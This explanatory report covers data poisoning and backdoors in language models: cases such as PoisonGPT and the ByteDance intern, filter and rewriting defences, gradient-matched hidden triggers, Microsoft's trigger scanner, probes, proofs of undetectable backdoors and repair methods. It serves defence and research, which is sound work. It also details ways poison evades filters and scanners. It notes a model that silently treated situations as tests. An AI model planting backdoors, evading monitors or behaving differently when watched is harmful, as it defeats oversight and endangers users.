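An employee with access to a training run can sabotage it without getting anything past a crawler or a filter. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said the incident had not affected its commercial models, and it later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. ByteDance described interference with the training process, not poisoned data. If Poison Fountain's members do work for AI companies, they could in principle do something similar, although the project's public method relies on outside websites.

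### Public demonstrations

Some of the most widely reported "attacks" were demonstrations by security researchers. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open-weight model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The company uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of its original developer, EleutherAI. Mithril called the model PoisonGPT, although it had edited the weights directly and had not poisoned any data.

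In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model through its training data. The attack took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Ten malicious examples were enough to make the model run code from elsewhere, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026). The attacks in *SilentCall* usually needed about 1,000, but a single demonstration need not be as reliable or as well hidden.

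In another demonstration, AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models that wrote normal code until asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models then inserted a potentially malicious addition every time. All these researchers controlled the models they altered, so they did not have to get poison into another developer's training set. They showed that someone could publish a convincing poisoned model.

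| Case | Was poisoning attempted? | Did it enter a training set? | Did it change a trained model? | Did users come to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Probably | In Common Crawl; use in training unconfirmed | Not shown | False search-based answers; further harm not measured |
| Chinese state media | Not shown | Yes | Yes in an experiment; probably in commercial models | Not measured |
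| Poison Fountain | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | None documented |
| r/poison | Yes | Unknown | Not shown | False search summary; further harm not documented |
| Nightshade | Yes, as self-defence | Unknown for commercial models | Yes in experiments | None documented |
| ByteDance intern | Sabotage, but not known to involve data | Not shown | Disrupted a research model's training | None, according to ByteDance |
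| PoisonGPT | Demonstration | No; direct edit of weights | Yes | None documented |
| Paxton-Fear's test | Demonstration | Yes, her own | Yes | None documented |

### How much does the silence tell us?

None of these cases, which run to December 2026, is a confirmed backdoor that an attacker planted in a widely used model through its training data. How reassuring that is depends on how likely such a backdoor would be to come to light. Let p be the chance, before considering the silence, that at least one widely used model has a malicious backdoor. Let d be the chance that someone would have found it and made it public by now. If there has been no such report, the chance becomes:

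p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10%. The silence then lowers the chance to 1.1% if d is 90%, but only to 9.5% if d is 5%.

d is probably high for general damage, because developers constantly test their models' abilities and users complain when quality falls. It should also be fairly high for a false claim that a model repeats to everyone, at least on subjects that auditors examine. It may be very low for a backdoor with a rare trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a backdoored model can appear normal in most cases. A company whose passwords leak through an AI agent may never suspect the model.

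Even a developer who notices the behaviour may not be able to prove an attack. The developer would have to find the responsible documents, show that the model behaves differently without them, and establish that someone wrote them to cause the behaviour. Outsiders can rarely attempt even the first step with a commercial model, because they cannot see its training data. The developer can see the data but may prefer not to publish what it finds.

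In the formula, the absence of reports can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, so it is also no evidence that hidden backdoors are common. It should lower the estimate most for backdoors that attackers use often, since each use gives a victim or an investigator another chance to notice. A backdoor that nobody has activated yet would have no victims to report it.

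## Can poisoned data be kept out of training?

A well-hidden backdoor may never come to light, so developers have good reason to stop poison before training. Removing most of it may not be enough. A simple backdoor takes about 250 documents whatever the size of the dataset, so what matters is how many get past the filter. If N poisoned documents arrive and k are enough for the attack, the filter must catch a share greater than:

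1 − k ÷ N

Researchers call the share of poison that a filter catches its *recall*. With k = 250, the required recall rises quickly:

| Poisoned documents that arrive | Recall needed |
|---|---|
| 500 | More than 50% |
| 1,000 | More than 75% |
| 5,000 | More than 95% |
| 50,000 | More than 99.5% |

An attacker can therefore offset a better filter by posting more poisoned text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concludes that filters need near-perfect recall, but its own results suggest that an imperfect filter can still help a lot against attacks that need a lot of poison, such as those that teach complicated behaviour. With the rare trigger, cutting the poison to a tenth reduced the share of prompts that produced the harmful command at least once in 32 answers from 20.0% to 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model.

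A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion cleaned documents would produce 9.7 million false alarms, alongside at most 5,000 poisoned documents. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem in the collections that chatbots search, noting that when attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber real ones unless the error rate is extremely low. Nobody could review that many flagged documents by hand, but a developer could discard them. Losing 0.1% of the web would do little harm unless the false alarms fell mostly on something scarce, such as text in a minority language.

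### Fixed copies and trusted sources

Checking files against their cryptographic hashes takes little computation, but when a dataset is a list of web addresses, the check can discard most of it, as it would with Conceptual Captions 3M. Sharing a fixed copy of the files avoids that loss. Neither measure removes poison that was in the dataset from the start, because a poisoned file would match its hash and be included in the fixed copy. A fixed copy does let a developer check whether a page later identified as poisoned was in the training data.

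*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests another approach, which is to rely more on trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text. If anonymous pages contain 400 poisoned documents and the developer trains on a random half of those pages, about 200 will remain, but the dataset will be less varied.

Weighting training text by quality score instead of by source can amplify poisoned data. Olmo 3's developers could repeat the highest-scoring text up to seven times, so 36 poisoned documents with high scores could appear 252 times in training. Repeats may have less effect on a model than 252 different documents would, but they increase its exposure to the poison without extra work by the attacker.

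### Comments and page versions

Graf and colleagues propose several defences against planted comments but did not test them. One is to separate comments from the main article when converting a page to text, then either drop them or filter them separately. Software that recognised WordPress comments would cover most of the pages with comments, because 85.2% of them run on WordPress. Dropping every comment would also remove useful discussion and leave any poison in the article itself.

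A developer could instead flag or give less weight to any page that lets visitors post without an account. Such pages make up only about 0.8% of the crawl, based on two of the team's counts (3.4% × 23%), so removing them all would discard little data. An attacker could get around this by creating accounts.

The team also suggests comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. Comparing copies could also help with Wikipedia, because vandalism timed to coincide with the copying would usually appear in one copy and be gone from the next. The developer would have to store older copies and sometimes wait for a newer one. Busy pages gain legitimate comments all the time, so a change is only weak evidence of an attack, and a malicious comment already in the oldest copy will not show up as a change.

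### What filters miss

Deduplication removes nearly identical documents. In tests by Graf and colleagues, it had no effect on planted comments, probably because the same comment under 250 different articles produces 250 different documents. Searching for repeated passages instead of repeated documents would catch a copied comment, but an attacker can easily have a language model write 250 versions of it.

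Quality filters mostly check form. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested public filters on the output of tools that opponents of AI have deployed. They found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples from one such tool, Poison Fountain. Yet 93.6% of its code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, an open coding model, compared with 95.0% of real code.

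They also tested text from *tarpits*, programs that trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. Only 16.4% of it survived filtering at first, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised that to 91.9%. Some common filters discard lines without closing punctuation, which probably explains the increase.

Some of this material has already reached sources of training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three of these tools' web addresses in Common Crawl, including output from a data-poisoning service. One tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, which shows that such text can get through a real data pipeline, although one page is very unlikely to have affected a model.

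Anomaly filters look for unusual examples, such as text to which a language model assigns low probability, and can fail badly when the poison is well written. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a study of poisoned training data offered as a way to improve test scores, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of clean and poisoned examples. On a set of tweets, the median was 233 for the clean examples and 59 for the poisoned ones, so the real tweets were more unusual by this measure. Across three datasets, the filter caught between 0% and 2.8% of the poison, less than deleting 5% of the data at random would have caught, while wrongly flagging up to 5% of the clean examples.

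Removing the *least* surprising examples would have worked much better on two of these datasets. But the defender would have to know that in advance, and such a filter would remove a lot of clear, ordinary prose from web data.

A language model can also read each example and judge whether it looks suspicious. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this and several anomaly detectors on a dataset in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned. The methods found between 0% and 40% of the poisoned examples, and most found none, because the poisoned examples resembled ordinary questions and answers on the same subject.

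Some specialised filters do far better. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets that combine images and text, caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 attacks, while wrongly removing 5.4% of the clean data. Three other filters caught averages of between 7.4% and 46.9%. Of 5,000 poisoned examples, *TraceGuard* would miss 80 at its average catch rate and 500 at its lowest, 90%. The first figure is below the threshold of 250 and the second is above it, but that threshold comes from text models, so the comparison only illustrates how much a few percentage points can matter.

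Screening with a language model also takes computing power. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it. Screening the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter model would therefore add about 5% to the computation needed for training. A screening model as large as the one being trained would add a third. The increase would be larger if the developer also screened text that it later discarded for other reasons.

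Poisoned data can get past filters even when the defender knows how the attack works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable fondness for it, then trained other models on the rest. Those models often came to favour the subject too. None of the 11 defences tested reliably stopped this, including a judge given a full description of the attack.

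However, most of these datasets contained only poisoned answers, and the effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned answers. The attack is therefore a greater threat to a developer who buys a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier than to one who trains on the open web.

### Rewriting the data

A developer can have a language model rewrite every document instead of deciding which ones to remove. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) applies this approach to fine-tuning data. For each training example, the method finds similar examples in a trusted dataset and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide to safe wording. The developer then trains only on the rewritten versions.

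In tests of five kinds of backdoor on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, rewriting lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Without the trusted examples, rewriting lowered it only to about 40%. In a timing test on one of the attacks, the whole process took 38.5% longer than with no defence. The models' average scores on seven standard tests did not fall.

Halloran and Bhatt also prove, under their assumptions, that trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely. The theorem does not quantify the increase, and in the experiments a lot of poison still gets through.

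The trusted examples made a bigger difference when the poison had no trigger. After fine-tuning on data that contained 2% harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 72.0% of harmful requests, up from 2.1%. Rewriting with trusted examples reduced this to 33.4%, but simple paraphrasing left it at 73.3% because it preserved the harmful meaning.

The same weakness appears in pretraining data. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in web pages that had passed the quality filters, with more than 250 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia. The last column below applies their results to 5,000 poisoned documents:

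| What had to survive | Share that survived | Left from 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% | 60 |
| Repetition of earlier instructions | 1.0% | 50 |
| Trigger for harmful compliance | 6.7% | 335 |
| False claim about a brand | 65.3% | 3,265 |

Rewriting would cut the gibberish attack to well below 250 documents, but most of the false claims would remain. The trigger in these tests was a meaningless string, which a rewriting model is unlikely to keep. A trigger that looks like ordinary content, such as a company's name, would probably survive more often.

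Rewriting trillions of tokens is also expensive, and it makes the rewriting model a new source of training data. If that model were itself poisoned, it could pass its planted behaviour on to the model trained on its output, as a teacher model can in distillation.

### A trigger that never appears in the data

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn a secret response to a secret prompt even if neither sequence appears in the training data. A defender may therefore not find such a backdoor by searching the data for suspicious strings that keep appearing with the same response. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners detect unauthorised use, but an attacker could use the same method.

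The method relies on gradients, the directions in which training pushes a model's parameters. The researchers first chose a random prompt and a random response. Using a model they had already trained, they calculated the gradient that would teach it to give that response. They then searched for other text that would push the parameters in nearly the same direction, by maximising:

cos(gradient from the secret pair, gradient from the poisoned text)

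The cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. A new model trained on enough of this text moves towards the secret response, even though that response is not in its training data.

The researchers tested models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters and poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens. To test for the secret, they checked whether each token of the response was among the model's top guesses. A model chooses from about 49,000 tokens, so a random token has only a 0.04% chance of being in its top 20. In the largest model, the observed result had a probability below 10⁻⁵⁵ of occurring by chance, which is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned something from the poison. This result is weaker than a reliable backdoor, however, because a token can be among the top guesses without being the one the model writes.

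Ordinary filters would have stopped this version of the attack. The poisoned text was a jumble of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated every sample as low quality. The attacker also had to know the target model's design and how it divides text into tokens. Indirect poison that reads like normal prose would be more dangerous. Some fine-tuning experiments have already come close to this. In one, a model learned the Terminator's villainous aims from examples of his good ones.

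### Letting many models vote

All these defences can fail against a new kind of poison. *Certified* defences instead offer a mathematical guarantee that holds for any poison, as long as there is not too much of it. The best-known example is *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which splits the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every answer. Each example is assigned to a group based only on its own content, so adding poison cannot move clean examples between groups. One added example can therefore affect only one model and its vote.

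Suppose 50 models classify a picture of a road sign. Of these, 31 vote for "stop", 12 for "speed limit" and 7 for various other signs. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote:

| Poisoned examples | Votes for "stop" | Votes for "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 12 |
| 9 | 22 | 21 |
| 10 | 21 | 22 |

Up to nine poisoned examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. In general, the number of poisoned examples the guarantee covers is about half the winner's lead in votes. With k models, that number can never exceed k/2, even if the vote is unanimous.

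With more models, the winning answer can lead by more votes, but each model trains on less data and makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images, a vote among 50 models was 70% accurate, and for half of the test images the guarantee held against at least nine added or removed training images. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56%, and the guarantee for half of the test images fell to at least five.

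Training many models need not take longer than training one. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made each model smaller to match its share of the data. Training 16 small image models took 2.9 hours, versus 5.3 hours for one large model. Using them took up to eight times as long, because all 16 had to process every picture.

The method is a poor fit for pretraining a large language model. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, all in agreement. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens evenly among 500 models would give each 11.8 billion, about right for a model with 590 million parameters under the Chinchilla rule. Running all 500 would take about 42 times as much computation as running one 7-billion-parameter model, and each would be far less capable than that model.

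The vote protects against poison by filtering out whatever appears in only a few documents, but this also removes rare but true information, and more computing power would not solve that problem. If only 100 documents mention a fact, at most 100 of the 500 models can learn it from them, and the others will probably outvote them.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that voting already comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided that the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data. If the conjecture is correct, there may be little room for improvement. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) achieves stronger guarantees with fewer models, but only against attackers who change labels.

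Voting looks more practical for post-training, where the datasets are smaller. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted it to models that write text. They distinguish between guaranteeing that an answer will not change and guaranteeing that it will not become one particular harmful answer. The second guarantee often holds against more poisoned examples. In the road-sign case, 10 poisoned examples could change the result, but it would take 16 for a sign that had no votes at first to win.

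In Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, voting reduced the success of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. They could also guarantee some of an agent's tool choices when an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the dataset. But every model has to run for each answer, and they consider the resulting delay an unsolved problem.

### Tracing behaviour back to its source

If poisoned data gets through and someone notices the result, the developer can try to find the documents responsible and remove them before training again. Methods for finding these documents are called *data attribution*. They approximate the effect of retraining the model without each document in turn, because actually doing so is impossible for billions of documents.

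In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compare the gradient from each training example with the gradient from examples of the bad behaviour. If the two point in similar directions, the training example may have helped cause the behaviour. To save time, the researchers use only the gradients from the last four blocks of the network and compress them. This let them process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

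One test of the method used models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The method had to distinguish 6,000 insecure examples from 6,000 similar but secure ones, using only their resemblance to the models' harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

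At the same speed, 1,000 chips could process Olmo 3's cleaned collection in less than four days. Accuracy is the greater obstacle. Even a method that ranked all 250 poisoned documents in the top 0.1% would leave 9.7 million candidates. An investigator would need other clues, such as a shared phrase or website, to narrow them down.

The result also depends on how the investigator measures the bad behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested attribution on fine-tuning data with several kinds of corruption, including a backdoor in Qwen3-8B that worked only in certain contexts. The measure that worked best for finding training examples with wrong answers differed from the one that worked best for finding examples with faulty explanations. An investigator who measures the wrong aspect of the behaviour may remove the wrong documents.

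Attribution might even help against indirect poison, since *Winter Soldier* builds text whose gradient matches that of the secret pair, but the investigator would need to know the pair first. These methods all start from an example of the bad behaviour, so they cannot find a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

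## Can a poisoned model be found out and repaired?

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see the training data, so it has to look for signs of poisoning in the model itself. The company doesn't know what the trigger or the planted behaviour would be. It can search for an input that sets off a backdoor, examine the model's internal activity, or retrain the model in the hope of removing any backdoor without first finding it.

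### Reconstructing a trigger

*Trigger reconstruction* means searching for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It works fairly well on image classifiers with few classes. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest change that makes the model put every picture in that class. If a tiny patch is enough for one class while the others need large changes, that class is probably the target of a backdoor.

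Language models have far too many possible inputs for this. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², triggers of five tokens. The defender also doesn't know which of the model's many possible answers the trigger should produce.

A defender who knows the planted behaviour may still be unable to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known harmful action and tried to find its trigger, such as a particular year. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the action, then compared those changes with components that people can interpret. This method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

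*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger. But this requires retraining every suspect model, which would be expensive for a site that hosts millions of models.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft researchers in February 2026, describes a scanner that needs no retraining. The researchers found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner can extract a short list of possible triggers from the model itself.

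The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue from there. It does this 510 times with different randomness settings. The poisoned models often wrote out examples from their poisoned training data, and between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the planted behaviour. The scanner then collects fragments of text that recur in these outputs, using a technique from biology for finding patterns in DNA.

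Next, it puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, where a lower score is more suspicious:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

The constants γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. Each of the three terms tends to fall when the fragment is a trigger:

- **Attention** measures how much the model draws on the fragment when it processes the rest of the prompt. The backdoored models processed the trigger largely in isolation.
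- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It drops sharply when the model is about to give a fixed reply.
- **The log-probability of the usual answer** drops when the fragment makes the model's normal response to the prompt unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious fragments on more prompts. To find backdoors with a fixed reply, it checks whether a fragment makes the model give nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions. To find backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether a fragment at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

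Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Planted behaviour | Base model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hostile phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
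| | Phi-4 reasoning, 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| | Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed reply (88%) and 5 of the 6 that produced insecure code. In three of the five fixed-reply cases it missed, it picked out pieces of the hostile phrase instead of the trigger. In the other two, the recurring fragments it collected did not include the trigger.

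The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because most of the backdoors also responded to parts of it. In the smallest models, a single token of the five-token trigger worked about half the time. One model wrote insecure code in response to a fragment that looked nothing like its trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor.

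An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses. It may also disappear without the attacker's effort, as it did when Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text.

The team also compared its scanner with two earlier ones. One of them did almost as well on the larger models, with detection rates of 77% on Llama and 92% on Phi-4-mini, against 83% and 100% for Microsoft's scanner. With only 12 models of each kind, each gap amounts to about one model. That earlier scanner did worse on Qwen and failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models.

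There were no false alarms among 13 clean models, but the sample is small. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, all 13 would still pass about one time in 18. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The researchers did not report false alarms for the insecure-code test.

Even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms on a site the size of Hugging Face. If one in 10,000 of its 3 million models had a backdoor of the kind the scanner handles best, the scanner would find about 264 of those 300 models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 30,000 clean ones. Checking the flagged models would still be easier than reviewing suspicious training documents, because each alarm comes with a suspected trigger that a reviewer can try.

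### Backdoors the scanner can miss

The test conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and the trigger came at the start of the user's message, where the scanner prompts the model to continue. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test models poisoned in pretraining, where an attacker might plant 250 documents among billions. A model would be much less likely to memorise those documents, and the trigger could be anywhere in the text.

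The scanner also requires more knowledge of the planted behaviour than the researchers suggest. It can search for a trigger without knowing what the trigger does, but its last step requires a way to recognise the harm. The researchers wrote one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code, and weighted the score differently for each. They also took the coding prompts from the same dataset as the poisoned examples. To find an agent that leaks passwords, someone would have to write another test and give the agent passwords it could leak.

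Microsoft lists other limitations. The scanner requires a model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model. It may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify copies of its model, and the company has not tested it on models that handle images or sound.

A trigger that isn't a particular string is harder still to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set the backdoor off. The test covered only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can only work with what that step produces.

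*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work on two other kinds of trigger. One consists of several short strings spread over a conversation, none of which has any effect alone. The other is fine-tuning the model.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model is running. In its simplest form it calculates:

s = w·h + b

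Here h is a list of numbers describing the activity at one point in the network. The defender uses examples to choose w and b so that s is high for one kind of activity and low for another.

Probes have worked very well on models with planted backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they detected when "sleeper agent" models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger.

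A defender could therefore build such a probe without knowing the trigger, but it would detect nothing until someone used the trigger. The probe is therefore more useful as an alarm in a running product than as a test before installation. It may also not score as highly on other families of models, and an attacker who knew about it could train the model to evade it.

Other tools turn a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first describes internal activity in ordinary language, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activity.

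This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, though they did become more informative. In a test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it. Anthropic also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its answers.

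In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was shifting from seeking a complete explanation of neural networks to building tools that could improve safety sooner. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning is a weaker safeguard. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

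### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detection tools will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker takes an ordinary classifier f and releases an altered version, f*:

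f*(x) = the attacker's chosen answer if x contains a valid signature, and f(x) otherwise

Suppose a tester D can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the model. The theorem states that, for every efficient D:

|P(D flags f*) − P(D flags f)| ≤ ε(n)

Here n is the length of the secret key, and ε(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any power of n. A test that flags the altered model would flag the clean one almost as often. If each query had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a billion billion queries would have about a 3 in 10²¹ chance of finding one. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable time, and much of the internet's security depends on the same assumption.

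A tester with access to the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures. The second construction prevents this for certain simple models, which pass the input through a layer of random numbers and train only what comes after it. The attacker uses the correct training method and data but chooses the "random" numbers to follow a hidden pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with access to the weights and all the training data.

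Both results require an attacker to control how the model is built or trained. Someone who only posts text on the web lacks that control, so neither result shows that poisoned data alone can create an undetectable backdoor. The second proof also does not cover large language models. Backdoors that language models learn from examples have so far left traces, such as memorised text and responses to inputs that resemble the trigger, which is why Microsoft's scanner works.

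The theorem is more relevant to someone who downloads a model from an untrusted publisher. If its assumptions hold, no amount of querying can guarantee that the model is clean, and for some types of model, access to the weights can't guarantee it either. But a defender might still be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect.

### Removing a known backdoor

Removal is easier if the defender knows the trigger and can see what it does inside the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger can make a harmful request resemble a harmless one in the model's internal activity. It proposes pruning (removing) selected neurons.

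It is hard to choose which part of a poisoned model to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. Using sparse autoencoders, it found components that almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it, but these components did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing some components in the main stream of information between the model's layers stopped the switch, and activating others made the model change language without any trigger. A defender who removes only the components that detect the trigger may therefore leave the planted behaviour in place.

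### Removing an unknown backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data removes some backdoors but leaves others almost untouched. Huang and colleagues tested another method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

The team tested agents that were built on Qwen3-8B and could use tools. The triggers were place names, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal style of writing. The actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The researchers describe the second backdoor as harmless, but in the experiments its action came from the same list as the attacker's. A defender who followed this method and stopped after the first step could leave the agent with a new dangerous backdoor.

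The first step had mixed results:

| Result of planting the second backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Original backdoor erased | 56 |
| Original trigger still recognised, but its action replaced | 19 |
| Original backdoor partly survived | 10 |
| Original backdoor persisted | 15 |
| Second backdoor failed to take hold | 15 |
| Total | 115 |

The paper's figure of 56% is therefore out of the 100 experiments in which the second backdoor worked. Out of all 115, it would be 49%. Leaving out the 15 failures is reasonable, because a defender knows the second trigger and can check whether it works.

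In 8 of the 19 cases where the original action was replaced, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time. This happened more often when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. With triggers of the same type, the original backdoor never persisted unchanged. A defender doesn't know which type of trigger the attacker used, but could in principle try several.

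The second step worked better. The researchers tried it in 40 runs, using two kinds of training example. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the examples taught the model simply to do the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when they taught it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action.

The paper concludes that this step removed almost all the backdoors that had survived the first. These counts are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because the 40 runs were weighted towards cases where the original backdoor had not persisted. A rate just below 5% can also still be risky for an agent that meets the trigger often. Over 20 independent encounters, the agent would have about a 64% chance of misbehaving at least once.

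Attackers can make the first step less effective by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, the first step erased only 28 of the 78 originals tested (36%). The second step still helped, and the success rate ended below 5% for 19 of the 21 originals tested.

Repair did little damage to the agents' ordinary abilities. Training them only to do the user's task lowered their success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. The original Qwen model completed only 50% to 69% of these tasks, depending on the type of task.

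### What remains after the repair

Huang and colleagues also examined a repaired model with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a model's internal activity at each layer makes it more likely to produce. The model no longer transferred money in response to the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the J-lens's top ten at some layers.

The traces could mean that further training might bring the backdoor back, as happened with the pirate experiment on Llama, but the researchers didn't test this. The traces could also partly reflect how the researchers built the lens. They used 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and repair data, whereas the original method uses about 1,000 examples of general text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noise from some positions in the text can distort the J-lens, and developed a version that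 removes much of that noise.

The repair may not work as well on a real attack, mainly because the researchers built both backdoors in the same way. In every poisoned example, the model announced that it had detected a trigger, using a phrase shared by all triggers of that type, and then carried out the action. Training a model to abandon one such routine could easily weaken another that looks almost the same, but a real attacker would have no reason to include the announcement.

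Some evidence suggests that such details matter. When the researchers had a different model write the poisoned examples for five unusually persistent backdoors, the first step erased four of them. The original versions had survived with success rates of 54% to 77%. The experiments also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and one simulated environment, so it is unknown whether the repair works on larger models or on poison from pretraining.

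### What a clean result means

A positive result from a scanner can be strong evidence that a model is poisoned. If the scanner finds a short string that makes the model give the same hostile answer to every question, anyone can check it. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the model is clean. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

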